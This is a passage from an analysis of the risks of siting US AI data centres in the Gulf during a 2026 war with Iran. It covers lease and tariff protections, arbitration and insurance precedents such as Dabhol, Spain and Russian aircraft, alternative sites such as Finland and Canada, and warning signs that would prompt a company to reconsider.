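| Ownership of the servers | The landlord owns them and charges no rent while the site is closed | Aircraft leased to Russian airlines: the owners carried the loss until insurers paid |
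| Fixed tariff | A price in a signed contract, with compensation if it rises | Power station in India and solar farms in Spain: the promises failed, and compensation was slow or partial |
| Arbitration abroad | A neutral location and a waiver of state immunity | Geothermal project in Indonesia: the developer collected after about six years |
| Right to remove equipment | Customs and export papers agreed in advance, and a right to wipe the machines | Aircraft in Russia: the state blocked removal |
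| Copies outside the region | Legal permission for encrypted copies, and regular recovery drills | Amazon's Gulf customers in 2026: copies abroad survived |
| Political-risk and war-risk insurance | Cover that the insurer cannot cancel during the year | India and Russia: insurers paid after legal disputes |

If the landlord owns the servers, the tenant has less money at risk but also less control over who handles the machines. That arrangement suits an open model. A developer running its own closed model may prefer to own the servers and accept the financial risk.

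The Dabhol power station in India is a well-known example of a long-term electricity contract that failed. Enron, General Electric (GE) and Bechtel built the plant for nearly $3 billion, and the state electricity board agreed to buy its power. The board stopped paying in 2001 and the plant shut down. In 2003 an arbitration panel ordered the US government's political-risk insurer to pay GE and Bechtel about $57 million. A Gulf state would be selling electricity rather than buying it, but an investor there would also depend on a public body keeping to the agreed price after the investor had spent its money.

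A government can cut a price that exists only in official rules, as Spain did with the payments it had promised to solar and wind farms. Investors won more than 20 arbitration awards, worth over €1 billion in total, but Spain resisted paying, so they pursued its property through courts in several countries. Those investors could rely on an investment treaty, which American companies lack in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A 15-year tariff in a ministry's brochure therefore gives them little protection until a state body with valuable property signs a contract for it.

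An arbitration award is easier to collect when the losing side has assets abroad. In 2000 the developer of a suspended Indonesian geothermal project won $261 million from two state companies. Collecting the money took about six more years, and most of it came from the state oil company's funds in New York banks. G42 and MGX have large holdings in the United States, so a tenant should ask for a guarantee from a parent company with American assets, as well as one from the subsidiary that runs the data centre.

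The right to remove equipment is the least reliable of these terms. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it kept hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft despite leases that let the owners take them back. A London court ruled in June 2025, more than three years after the loss, that war-risk insurers had to pay for many of them. Servers are harder to remove than aircraft, which can fly out before a government orders them to stay. Moving a gigawatt of servers takes trucks, customs officers and weeks of work, so a tenant should plan to wipe the machines and not rely on getting them back.

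Insurance has a better record, but insurers can withdraw quickly. Some cancelled ships' war cover on seven days' notice in 2026, according to Insurance Business' *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market*. Aviation insurers mostly negotiated higher premiums instead, a practice that *How aviation war risk cover survived the Middle East conflict intact* (Rosanes, 2026) traces to the dispute over Russia. Unlike an airline, a data centre cannot route around the danger, so its insurer has less reason to keep covering it. The war may eventually produce closer precedents, as Hart Energy (2026) reported in March that a legal battle had already begun over who would pay for damaged Gulf energy plants.

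### Where the company and Washington part ways

A company weighs its own gains and losses, while a licensing government also has to consider everyone else's. If a thief copies a model, the developer loses sales until it releases a better one, but hackers may use the stolen copy to attack other people for years. If Iran threatens an American company's cluster, the company may expect the US military to help defend it. Brookings warns that concentrating training clusters abroad could draw Washington into new security commitments, and compares the danger to the world's dependence on chips from Taiwan.

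The public may also bear some of the cost of Gulf data centres. In March 2026 the US government launched a reinsurance facility of up to $20 billion to keep ships insured in the Gulf. A similar scheme for data centres would make Gulf sites cheaper for their owners by shifting war losses to American taxpayers. In the host country, other electricity customers and the state oil company may pay for the low tariff.

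Decisions that are prudent for each company can be risky for the United States. Suppose five American developers each put a fifth of their computers in the UAE. Each could survive losing those computers, but a single war could remove a fifth of their combined capacity. A limit on the share of total capacity in any one region would cap this loss, but no company has a reason to propose one.

The US government can also want a site that makes little commercial sense. When the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its chip rules for the UAE in July, the reasons it gave in the Federal Register included the country's help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Neither reason makes a data centre in Abu Dhabi safer for its tenant. A company that builds there partly to please the US government should ask it to share the risk.

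The July rule grants approval by company rather than by type of work. OpenAI can import chips without a licence whether it plans to serve a bank or train its next model. BIS has also dropped its export control on model weights, so the choice of work now rests mostly with the developers. Washington could correct this by making approval depend on what the chips will run and requiring separate permission for any unreleased model.

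### The alternatives

| Place | Price of power | Typical time to first operation | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.3 cents per kWh on average; about 12.5 for on-site gas | 24 months | Grid queues, local opposition |
| UAE | About 5 to 8 cents | 22 months before the war | Attack, host access, G42's chip approval |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.8 cents if the cloud rate applies | Grid connection promised in under 27 to 30 months | Attack, host access, chip licences |
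| Finland | About 5 cents wholesale in 2024, before grid charges and tax | Two to three years | Transmission bottlenecks, Russian sabotage |
| Canada | Cheap, with much hydroelectric power | Two to three years | Competition for hydroelectric power, slow grid expansion |
| India | Usually higher than in the Gulf | Two to three years, sometimes far longer | Land disputes, slow power lines, conflict with Pakistan |

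The times for every country except Saudi Arabia come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who exclude the time spent finding land and getting planning permission. Individual projects vary widely. Amazon and Anthropic had nearly 500 MW running in Indiana within 18 months, while the American company Colt took six years after buying the land to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai.

Excluding the war, the paper's model ranks the UAE first of ten countries, with returns 3.5% higher than in the United States. A short war that delayed construction by six months and raised costs would make the UAE's returns 1.7% lower than those in the United States. A long war, with a year's delay and higher premiums, would make them 7.8% lower and put the UAE sixth. The UAE's peacetime lead is believable partly because Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the paper, has long opposed building American AI data centres there. The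 war scenarios are much less certain, because good data on delays and insurance are scarce.

Finland and Canada are the most realistic alternatives for training. Both have cheap power and a cool climate, and neither faces threats to bomb its data centres. By the same model, cooling in a hot country costs about $600 million more per gigawatt over a site's life than in Finland. The United States does not enforce its chip licence requirement for ordinary customers in Finland, Canada or India, which removes another source of delay. Finland's neighbours Norway, Sweden and Denmark also offer some combination of low energy taxes, faster permits and investment in the grid.

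India's main attraction is the 20-year tax holiday it has promised foreign data centre operators that serve customers worldwide. This could save an eligible 100 MW site more than $500 million. If the saving grows in proportion to site size, a gigawatt site would save over $5 billion. By comparison, the Saudi tariff is worth $1 billion to $1.7 billion over 12 years at a 10% discount rate. But the tax holiday helps only if the site makes a profit, and a long wait for power would cancel much of the gain.

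For training, a company should therefore start with an American site that already has power, then look at Finland or Canada. The Gulf is the better choice for customers who must keep their data there. In Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*, a Morgan Stanley analyst expects cloud companies to move some large projects to Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia. But Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks told the same publication in May that he had seen no slowdown in the Gulf.

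### When to reopen the decision

A lasting peace and chips that resist tampering would be good reasons to reconsider a refusal to place work in the Gulf. A company that already operates there should agree with its landlord and insurer on which events will trigger a review, and give someone the authority to act when they occur.

| Warning sign | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Heavy fighting resumes, or Iran hits another data centre | Move services abroad and wipe closed models from the site |
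| War cover costs more than 0.8% of the site's value, or the insurer gives notice | Whether the owner can still justify the site by its cheap power |
| The power connection slips by six months | Whether an alternative site would now open sooner |
| G42's chip approval lapses on 6 April 2027 | Any expansion that depends on G42 buying the chips |
| The landlord cannot name a customer's ultimate owner | The whole lease, because Washington could stop the supply of chips |
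| The host delays visas for security staff or refuses an inspection | Whether closed models can stay on site |
| The host asks for users' conversations or different political answers | The service itself, not just the wording of the contract |
| A military customer moves into the same building | Whether civilian work should move out |
| A recovery drill abroad fails | All work that the company could not afford to lose |

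Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* takes "U.S. companies" to mean companies headquartered in the United States. A tenant waiting for new servers from G42 should ask G42 by January, well before the April deadline, whether it plans to move or to reapply.

Customers may have only a few weeks to leave after an attack. In March, Amazon began advising its Bahrain customers to move, and the whole region was offline by the end of April (Dalatey, 2026, *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War*).
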